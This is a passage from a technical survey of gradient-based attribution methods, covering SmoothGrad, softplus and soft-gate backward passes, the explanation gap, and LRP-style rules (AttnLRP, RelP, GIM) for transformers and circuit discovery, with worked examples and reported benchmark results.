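Later measurements are mixed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reveals pixels in order of attribution and records how fast the model's confidence rises. SmoothGrad scored lowest of six methods on all six networks. On ResNet101, it scored 0.18 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.40. The comparison leaves out the plain gradient, so it does not show whether smoothing improved or worsened the maps.

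### Softplus in both passes

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The derivative of softplus, 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), rises gradually from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the rise steeper, and softplus approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, first used softplus in an attack. They wanted to alter an image imperceptibly so that its attribution map matched a chosen target while the network's output stayed the same. Searching for such an image by gradient descent requires the derivative of the map, which involves the network's second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero wherever they exist, so they give the search no direction. The researchers therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and a large β, then tested the resulting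 image on the original network.

The attack worked on all six methods tested, including the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule. For each method, it altered 100 ImageNet images given to VGG-16. The maps for the altered images closely resembled the targets, no image changed class, and the median change in the output was on the order of 10⁻³.

They explain the gradient geometrically. The images that share one output value form a surface perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient turns sharply while the output stays constant, the surface must bend sharply. They prove that in a softplus network the gradient, scaled to length 1, changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces the factor β to the individual softplus unit, whose second derivative is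 at most β/4.

This suggests a defence that Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing, which computes the map on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and a small β, around 1. Lowering β on the manipulated images restored the original maps. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect but took 10 to 50 passes instead of one.

They also prove a link between the two methods for a single unit, ReLU(w·x). The gradient of its softplus version equals the ReLU gradient averaged over bell-shaped logistic noise added to the input, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β when w has length 1. They emphasise that the theorem covers only one layer. For deeper networks, they report only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

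The softplus copy is a different model because softplus exceeds ReLU by up to ln 2/β, which is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 10. In the three-unit network with β = 1, the excess at unit 2 is multiplied by −2, and the class A score falls from 1 to 0.74. In a deep network, the excess from each layer also feeds into the next.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, make the same replacement in trained networks, without retraining, to measure how pairs of inputs interact. They rely on the result that the replacement barely changes a network's outputs and attributions. Relying on this is reasonable for a large β, such as the value of 10 in one of their illustrations. With β near 1, a user should check that the modified network still gives the original model's predictions before using its map to explain them.

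### Softening only the backward pass

Backward-only softening leaves the predictions untouched. One version replaces the ReLU gate with

Φ(z/τ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The temperature τ sets the width of the transition. At z = 0 the gate is ½, and an inactive unit just below zero still passes on almost half of its signal.

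At (2, 1), the hidden units of the three-unit network receive 3, 1 and −1. With τ = 1, their gates are 0.999, 0.841 and 0.159, instead of 1, 1 and 0. Multiplying the gates by the output weights for class A, (1, −2, 1), gives (0.999, −1.683, 0.159). The signal at x₁ is 0.999 − 1.683 − 0.159 = −0.84, and the signal at x₂ is 0.999 + 1.683 + 0.159 = 2.84.

SmoothGrad gives the same map when it adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, to both inputs. The noise ε adds w·ε to the usual value z of a hidden unit with weight vector w. This term is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the unit is active with probability Φ(z/(σ‖w‖)). All three weight vectors have length √2, so this probability is Φ(z). Only constant weights multiply the gates, so averaging the gradient is the same as replacing each gate with its probability of being active.

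If the weight vectors differ in length, a single temperature corresponds to different amounts of noise at different units. The map is still the gradient of a network with one hidden layer, whose activation function is

zΦ(z/τ) + τφ(z/τ)

where φ is the normal density. This function looks like GELU, which is zΦ(z), but GELU's derivative is Φ(z) + zφ(z), so the soft gate is not the derivative of GELU.

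The identity no longer holds when a second layer is added. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), but only SmoothGrad gives the same result for both. The table shows the results at x = 1, with noise and temperature both equal to 1. In the middle row, the smooth activation function above replaces ReLU in the forward and backward passes.

| Method | ReLU(x) | ReLU(ReLU(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.84 |
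| Smooth activation in both passes | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft gates in the backward pass only | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The two ReLUs in the second program always switch on and off together. Under noise, both are active 84% of the time, so the average product of their gates is 0.84. Backward-only softening instead multiplies their separate averages, giving 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.71. In larger networks, the noisy input to a deeper unit is also no longer Gaussian, and its average may differ from the input the unit receives without noise.

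With two inputs, backward-only softening can fail to be a gradient. For positive inputs and τ = 1, the soft map of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) is

V(x) = Φ(x₁ − x₂) × (Φ(x₁), −Φ(x₂))

At (2, 1), the derivative of V₁ with respect to x₂ is −0.24, and the derivative of V₂ with respect to x₁ is −0.20. The two differ because the forward pass uses hard gates, so the outer unit receives x₁ − x₂, while the backward pass uses Φ(x₁) and Φ(x₂) as the slopes of the inner units. Using the smooth activation in the forward pass as well makes the cross-derivatives equal again.

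### Semantic Pullbacks on convolutional networks

Satkiewicz and colleagues, whose softened pooling rule appeared in the previous section, use soft gates throughout the backward pass. They call the resulting family of methods Semantic Pullbacks. The pullback is the backward signal computed with the input's gates and switches held constant. In a network of ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the gradient, so any difference from the gradient on their convolutional networks comes from the softening.

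| Layer | Backward rule |
|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional | Transposed weights, as in the gradient |
| Batch normalisation | Fixed scaling, as in the gradient |
| ReLU | Multiply the signal by Φ(z/0.6) |
| Max-pooling | Divide the signal by a softmax with temperature 0.3 |
| GELU or SiLU | Multiply by the forward gate, without differentiating the gate |

They argue that a visual feature usually involves several units, some of which may lie just below their thresholds. A hard gate removes these units from the map, and a tiny change to the image can bring them back. If the value a unit receives is normally distributed around its current value z with standard deviation τ, the average gate is Φ(z/τ). They also assume that the units vary independently, which is needed for the whole backward pass to approximate an average pullback. The two nested ReLUs above violate this assumption completely,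 and units in a real network share many of their inputs.

Softening also violates completeness, the property that motivates the pullback. At (2, 1), the soft map for class A with τ = 0.6 is (−0.95, 2.95), and its dot product with the input is 1.05 instead of 1.

Satkiewicz and colleagues evaluated the method on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet50, VGG11 and a transformer. They replaced the gradient with the soft pullback in four procedures:

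- a single backward pass
- SmoothGrad
- FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the input
- gradient ascent, which takes five steps that raise the class score and uses the total change in the image as the map

With five measures and three networks, this makes 60 comparisons. The soft pullback did better in 46 and worse in 7, and the other 7 were inconclusive by a 95% bootstrap interval. The researchers did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons.

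On ResNet50, the single-pass results were as follows, with SmoothGrad for comparison.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Soft pullback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| Max sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Focus (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

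Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on the target class in a mosaic of images. The two correlations compare attributions with the effects of altering parts of the image. On VGG11, infidelity fell from 100.1 to 16.3 and max sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.21.

Satkiewicz and colleagues rescale each map for the best fit before computing infidelity, so the fall from 83.3 to 6.0 reflects a better pattern of predictions and could not have come from merely shrinking the map. Because the test replaces square patches of the image, the changes being predicted are large.

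The soft pullback did better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks. It did worse in three of the others, and four were inconclusive. All seven used one of the correlation measures with SmoothGrad or FusionGrad. Softening therefore adds little on the correlation measures once noise has averaged the gates, as expected if the two operations partly have the same effect.

However, SmoothGrad's infidelity is 11 times as high as the soft pullback's, whereas the two should be similar if the soft pullback were only a faster approximation to SmoothGrad. The difference may arise because a temperature of 0.6 at every layer corresponds to a much wider neighbourhood than the input noise does, or because the finite number of noise samples left errors in SmoothGrad's maps. Satkiewicz and colleagues do not compare the soft pullback with the neighbourhood average that is supposed to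 justify it. The soft pullback is also faster, taking 0.10 seconds for a batch of ten images on ResNet50, against 2.63 seconds for SmoothGrad.

The results are less favourable on the random-logit check, scored here as the correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random one. On ResNet50, the reported value was 0.03 for the gradient and 0.06 for the soft pullback. These values can understate the typical size of the correlation, because each is the absolute value of an average in which positive and negative correlations can cancel. The standard deviations, 0.23 and 0.42, are much larger than the averages. The root-mean-square correlation, which combines the average and standard deviation, is a better guide to typical size, and it is about 0.23 for the gradient and 0.42 for the soft pullback.

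| ReLU temperature, ResNet50 | Infidelity | Max sensitivity | Root-mean-square correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 25.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Softer gates make the maps for two classes more similar, or more nearly opposite. This may be because very soft gates all approach ½, so the backward pass multiplies the signal by almost the same matrices for every image. A long product of fixed matrices tends to align the signal with a few directions, whichever class it starts from. The effect is far weaker than under the z+ rule. A temperature of 0.4 gives most of the improvement in infidelity with less loss of class sensitivity than the default of 0.6.

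With five ascent steps, the soft pullback's infidelity on ResNet50 is 5.4, compared with 29.5 for ordinary gradient ascent. The changes it makes to an image are also easier to recognise. For example, with ten steps towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich. But the reported correlation with the map for a random class is also higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.002 for gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method reuses visual structures that several classes share.

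### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the network's frequencies to argue that smoother maps lose faithfulness. A high frequency means that the score oscillates quickly as the input changes. Differentiating a wave of frequency ω multiplies its height by ω, so the gradient amplifies the fastest oscillations. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave's height by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which suppresses the fastest oscillations. SmoothGrad does both, so it responds most strongly to frequencies near 1/σ.

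The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) has a ripple that never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the function's derivative, 1 + cos(100x), ranges from 0 to 2. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 multiplies the ripple's contribution to the derivative by about 0.000004, so SmoothGrad returns almost exactly 1 everywhere and doesn't show the ripple, even though it is part of the function.

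Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap between a model f and the smoother model f̃ that an explanation implicitly describes as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The gradient has a gap of zero. In the three-unit network, most of the gap for SmoothGrad with noise of 0.71 comes from points near a boundary. At (2, 1), where the smoothed map is (−0.84, 2.84) and the gradient is (−1, 3), the contribution to the integral is 0.05. At (1.51, 1.49), close to a boundary, it is 0.48. Crossing that boundary to (1.49, 1.51) changes the smoothed map only from (−0.51, 2.51) to (−0.49, 2.49), while the gradient jumps from (−1, 3) to (0, 2).

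For most methods the smoother model is not available, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap. They compute the expected frequency of a map, which is high when neighbouring pixels have very different scores, and take its difference from the gradient's expected frequency. The next table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10⁴, for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network uses ReLU and the other uses softplus with β = 0.9.

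| Method | ReLU: frequency | ReLU: gap proxy | Softplus: frequency | Softplus: gap proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad has the largest gap on the ReLU network. Training with softplus from the start gives an even smoother map with no gap, because the map is the gradient of the model in use. The benefit of smoothing after training also depends on the network. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 6% on a pretrained ResNet50, compared with 27% on the small ReLU network.

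The proxy misses many differences between maps. Reversing the sign of every score, or shifting the whole map sideways, leaves the map's expected frequency almost unchanged but can make the true gap large. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients score close to zero even though they measure something different from the gradient. Guided backpropagation probably scores zero on the softplus network only because the software found no ReLUs to modify. The proxy is most informative for methods such as SmoothGrad, which do little except remove high frequencies.

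The theory linking a network's frequencies to the graininess of its maps also relies on strong simplifications. The proof treats the network as a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that predicts from similarity to training examples, and assumes a single training example and highly correlated neighbouring pixels. The experiments on convolutional networks agree with the theory, but a vision transformer trained with GELU had a slightly higher expected frequency than one trained with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of the prediction.

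Training with smoother activations can also reduce accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy, only 60% on Imagenette, to compare networks at similar performance. When they removed this limit, the networks with smoother activations reached lower accuracy than those with sharper ones. Some of the fine detail that smoothing removes was therefore helping the networks classify images.

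### Small steps and large steps

The size of the changes a user cares about determines whether a smoother map describes the model or a similar one. The next table uses the maps for class A at (2, 1), with SmoothGrad at a noise level of 0.71.

| Change | Actual effect on the score | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| x₁ falls to 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.69 |
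| x₂ falls to 0 | −3 | −3 | −2.84 |

The gradient is exact for the small change. For the two large ones, SmoothGrad's total squared error is 0.50, half the gradient's.

For random changes, there is a general result. Integration by parts gives, for Gaussian noise,

E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the model's scores on noisy copies of x. It depends only on those scores, so signed SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred model but also describes how the original model responds to noise of that scale.

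Softplus replacement has no such guarantee in a deep network, because the softplus copy's scores are not averages of the model's scores. Backward-only softening has no such guarantee either, so the evidence for Semantic Pullbacks is empirical. That evidence is strong for replaced patches but doesn't cover tiny changes, where the gradient is exact by definition.

In the manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues, the gradient resembles the attacker's target and correctly predicts the effects of tiny changes. The smoothed map is close to the map of the unaltered image and describes how the model behaves more widely around both images. It better serves a user who wants to know which parts of a photograph the classifier relies on. But someone who used it to audit the model for fragility would miss the problem, because smoothing removes the sharp local variation that made the attack possible.

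Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of perturbations as a choice of which neighbourhood counts as local, and ask researchers to report such choices. For SmoothGrad, this means reporting the type of noise as well as its size. Independent noise at every pixel makes a photograph grainy and unlike most training images, so the best linear fit to the model's scores on such pictures may not predict how the scores change when an object is removed or the lighting changes.

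## Transformers, where gates and attention weights are held fixed

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, consist mostly of smooth operations. They usually use GELU or SiLU as activation functions, divide vectors by their size, and average over tokens (words, pieces of words or image patches) with weights that change gradually. Researchers still replace the derivatives of these operations, most often by treating one factor of a product as a constant during the backward pass.

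### A gate that changes smoothly

ReLU, GELU and SiLU all have the form f(x) = g(x) × x, where g is the gate. For SiLU, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The product rule gives

f′(x) = g(x) + x g′(x)

The derivative of x g(x) is g(x) + x g′(x), and the pullback keeps only g(x). For ReLU, the dropped term x g′(x) is zero away from the kink, but for SiLU it can be larger in magnitude than g(x). At x = −2, SiLU's gate is 0.119 and the dropped term is −0.210, so the derivative is −0.091 and the pullback has the opposite sign.

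| x moves from −2 to | Actual change in SiLU | Derivative's prediction | Pullback's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.238 | −0.182 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 2.000 | −0.363 | 0.477 |

The derivative accurately estimates the change in f for the small step. The pullback gives the exact change when x is set to zero, because g(x) = f(x)/x is the slope of the line from the origin to (x, f(x)). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference uses the same slope. Neither the derivative nor this slope gives the correct change when x moves to 2.

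SiLU's gate is also the derivative of softplus, so in a network with one hidden layer of SiLU units, the pullback is the exact gradient of the same network with softplus units. With more layers this generally fails, as it did for soft ReLU gates, because the forward pass still uses SiLU. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their pullback on convolutional networks and a transformer. On the transformer, it did better than the gradient in 13 of the 20 comparisons and worse in four.

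### Dividing by a length

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Before each layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the subtraction and, apart from constants, divides the vector by its length.

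Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output with respect to the inputs is (0.128, −0.096). The second entry is negative because raising the second input makes the vector longer, which shrinks the first output. Holding the length at 5 during the backward pass changes the gradient to (0.2, 0).

| (3, 4) changes to | Actual change in first output | Derivative's prediction | Prediction with fixed length |
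|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.38 | −0.6 |
| (3, 0) | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Holding the length fixed gives the exact answer when the new vector is as long as the old one, as in the first row. It misses the effect in the third row, where removing the second input raises the first output.

Much of the interest in this substitution comes from the result in the last row. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so gradient times input sums to zero (0.384 − 0.384), although the output is 0.6. Holding the length fixed gives attributions of (0.6, 0), which do sum to the output. However, the resulting signal is no longer the gradient of any function, because its cross-derivatives differ. Its first component, 1/length, changes with the second input at a rate of −0.032, while its second component is always 0 and so does not change with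 the first input.

### Attention and other products

To move information between tokens, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The attention score is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores for token i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ of the values. An input can change this output through the values, or through the queries and keys, which determine the weights. Holding the weights constant removes the path through the queries and keys.

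For a product u × v, holding u constant gives the signal (0, u). This is not the gradient of any function, because its cross-derivatives, 0 and 1, are unequal. The ordinary gradient is (v, u), so gradient times input sums to twice the output. The same error occurs in DeepLIFT when products have no rule of their own. A third option halves the signal to both factors. For a single product, this is the gradient of uv/2, and the attributions sum to uv.

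Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, justify the halving with an example in which a query and a key both depend on one input, x = 3. With weights 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting x to zero lowers the product by 180, but gradient times input gives 360, so halving gives the correct value. A component that feeds only the query, however, would receive 90 after halving, even though removing it also lowers the product by 180. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is too coarse in such cases.

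All these changes are easy to program with PyTorch's detach function, which makes a quantity constant for the backward pass without altering its value. To halve the signal through y, the program computes ½y + ½[y], where [y] is the constant copy.

### Four sets of rules

Ali and colleagues proposed conservative LRP for transformers in 2022, and AttnLRP followed in 2024. RelP and GIM, both from 2025, use similar rules to find the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour.

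| Operation | Conservative LRP | AttnLRP | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Denominator constant | Denominator constant | Denominator constant | Denominator constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Gate constant in later versions | Gate constant | Gate constant | Ordinary derivative |
| Softmax | No signal | Ordinary derivative | No signal | Derivative at temperature 2 |
| Attention weights × values | Weights constant | Halved | Weights constant | Halved |
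| Queries × keys | No signal | Halved | No signal | Halved |
| Gated product in the feed-forward layer | No rule originally | Halved | Halved | Halved |

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that early implementations of conservative LRP applied its rules only inside the attention blocks. It also notes that AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance. The softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores, and that part absorbs relevance as a bias would.

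AttnLRP and GIM halve the backward signal to a query or key twice, once at the product of attention weights and values and once at the query–key product. This leaves the signal at a quarter of its usual strength, not counting any change to the softmax.

### Attribution patching and RelP

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a single component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and record the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the changes from one backward pass:

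(n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Here n is the component's activation in each prompt and L is the output measure. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is the same as gradient times input, with the second prompt as the reference.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula but replaced the derivative with the signal from the LRP rules. They tested it on indirect object identification, in which two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt swaps the names, and L is the difference between the two names' scores. Over 100 pairs of prompts, they correlated each method's estimates with the results of activation patching.

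| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
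| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

The gains on attention outputs were mostly small, and attribution patching was slightly better on GPT-2 Small (0.979 against 0.962). The largest model, Qwen2-7B, had the lowest RelP correlations in all three places.

In these runs on the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP fixed only the normalisation denominators and the activation gates, without the attention rule in the table of methods, so those two changes account for the whole improvement. Nanda had already blamed normalisation for attribution patching's errors in the residual stream. The (3, 4) example suggests why a fixed denominator helps there. Swapping two names probably replaces one residual vector with another of similar length, and for such a change the fixed length is accurate while the derivative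 is not.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for the features that make a verb agree with its subject. With RelP, they found sets of features about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps, using one backward pass.

### Attention self-repair

A high correlation with activation patching is only as informative as activation patching itself, which changes one component at a time. Edin and colleagues argue that this underestimates the importance of attention scores because of an effect they call attention self-repair. If two tokens carry the same information and both receive large weights, lowering one score moves its weight to the other token, and the output hardly changes.

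The derivative has the same blind spot. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j and gⱼ the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the differences between them are zero. Only differences involving tokens with tiny weights contribute to the derivative, so it is close to zero.

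Suppose three tokens have scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). The weights are about (0.495, 0.495, 0.009) and the output is 0.991. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only 0.009, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.324. Multiplying each of these two scores by the output's derivative with respect to it, then adding the results, gives 0.036.

GIM leaves the forward pass alone but computes the softmax derivative at temperature 2, that is, with the scores halved. This flattens the weights to (0.468, 0.468, 0.063), so the third token counts for more. The estimate rises to 0.119, still far below the joint effect.

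Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In plots for these cases, the temperature change brought the estimates closer to the effect of removing the two largest scores together.

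The ablations give a different picture of what makes GIM work. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time on five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and six text classification datasets. Comprehensiveness measures the damage from deleting the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the loss when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. Averaging their results over the 30 combinations gives:

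| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax derivative | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary normalisation derivative | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The correction for self-repair is the method's new idea, but it makes the least difference. Self-repair may be common and still have little effect on these scores, because much of the evidence reaches the output through the value vectors.

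Whether the joint effect is the right target depends on which change a user wants to measure. Edin and colleagues assume that any change to the input affects all the interacting scores at once, but say this may be false for some inputs and models. For a user who wants to know the effect of editing one score, the right target is 0.009, and the ordinary derivative is closer to it.

### A comparison on circuits

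The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find a circuit, a small set of components that is enough for a task. The evaluator keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others' activations with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the original score difference remains. Averaging this over circuit sizes gives the circuit performance ratio. The ratio can exceed 1 because leaving out components that work against the answer raises the score above the full model's.

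When Edin and colleagues ranked the connections between components, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best version of Integrated Gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient. On a second measure, computed from the absolute sizes of the attributions, GIM scored about the same as Integrated Gradients. They suggest that GIM's advantage comes from separating positive from negative contributions.

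Arora and colleagues compared more of the rules in 2026, ranking whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that included indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They added a measure called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and checks only whether the right answer still outscores the alternative. The table shows validation scores, with the performance ratio for indirect objects in two models on the right.

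| Method | Performance ratio | Compactness | GPT-2, indirect objects | Llama, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| RelP, attention weights fixed | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| RelP, ordinary attention | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
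| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 1.83 | 2.22 |

On GPT-2, RelP scored about 0.25 with the attention weights fixed, roughly the same as a random ranking, and 1.41 when the signal could also pass through the queries and keys. On Llama, RelP scored higher with the weights fixed, so neither treatment of the softmax is a safe default.

AttnLRP differs from RelP with ordinary attention only in halving the two attention products, and it averages 1.32 compared with RelP's 0.85. This agrees with the GIM ablations, where halving mattered most. AttnLRP holds the activation gates constant and GIM does not, yet they score almost the same. They also treat the softmax differently, so the effects of these two differences could cancel, but the comparison gives no evidence that these methods succeed because of the pullback at GELU or SiLU.

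The benefit also depends on the size of the units being ranked. When Arora and colleagues ranked individual feed-forward neurons in Llama, AttnLRP averaged 1.63 over eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, compared with 1.49 for gradient times input and 6.22 for Matryoshka attribution.

Matryoshka attribution learns a score for every component by gradient descent instead of using a hand-written backward rule. At each step, it keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, measures the result and adjusts the scores. With plain gradient descent, the first step is, on average, a reweighted form of Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues train it on the same score difference that the performance ratio measures, which gives it an advantage on this benchmark. It produces one ranking for a whole task, so it does not replace a map for a single prompt.

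### Leave-one-out scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compares attributions with the change in output after removing one input. Its simplest example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. The halving rule gives different attributions depending on which pair the program multiplies first.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
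| Halving, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance even without any ReLUs. You et al. confirmed this with a small softmax-free attention network trained on handwritten digits. Computing the same product in two orders gave two AttnLRP maps with a correlation of 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both orders, but they were also inaccurate by this measure, with a correlation of −0.37.

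They then tested BERT, a 12-layer language model, on short film reviews from SST and long ones from IMDB. They removed tokens by masking them from attention. The last two columns show the gap between the effects of deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first, where higher is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, deletion gap |
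|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, blocking the signal through the softmax more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. On IMDB the gain was negligible. On GPT-2, by contrast with SST, blocking that signal severely degraded the attributions. The tasks may explain the difference. The evidence from a word such as "dreadful" can pass through the value path, whereas naming the recipient of a gift depends on which tokens the model attends to.

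Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. If a review contains "dreadful" twice, removing either word may change little, for the same reason that self-repair hides attention scores. On SST, leave-one-out's deletion gap was 0.78, below AttnLRP's 0.83. Still, these results show that the two LRP variants measure different things and neither closely predicts the effect of removing a single token.

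### Relevance that sums to the output

Image transformers often merge patches between layers or restrict attention to windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for some of these steps. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended AttnLRP to five such models by using the ordinary gradient wherever a rule was missing. They measured conservation as the total relevance at the pixels divided by the class score, so 1 means perfect conservation. The pointing score is the share of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

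| Model | AttnLRP: pointing | AttnLRP: relevance sum | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: relevance sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

As in the (3, 4) example, the zeros arise because a normalisation step that keeps its ordinary derivative makes gradient times input sum to zero. The maps still look plausible because the positive and negative scores cancel only in the total, so some pixels still score higher than others.

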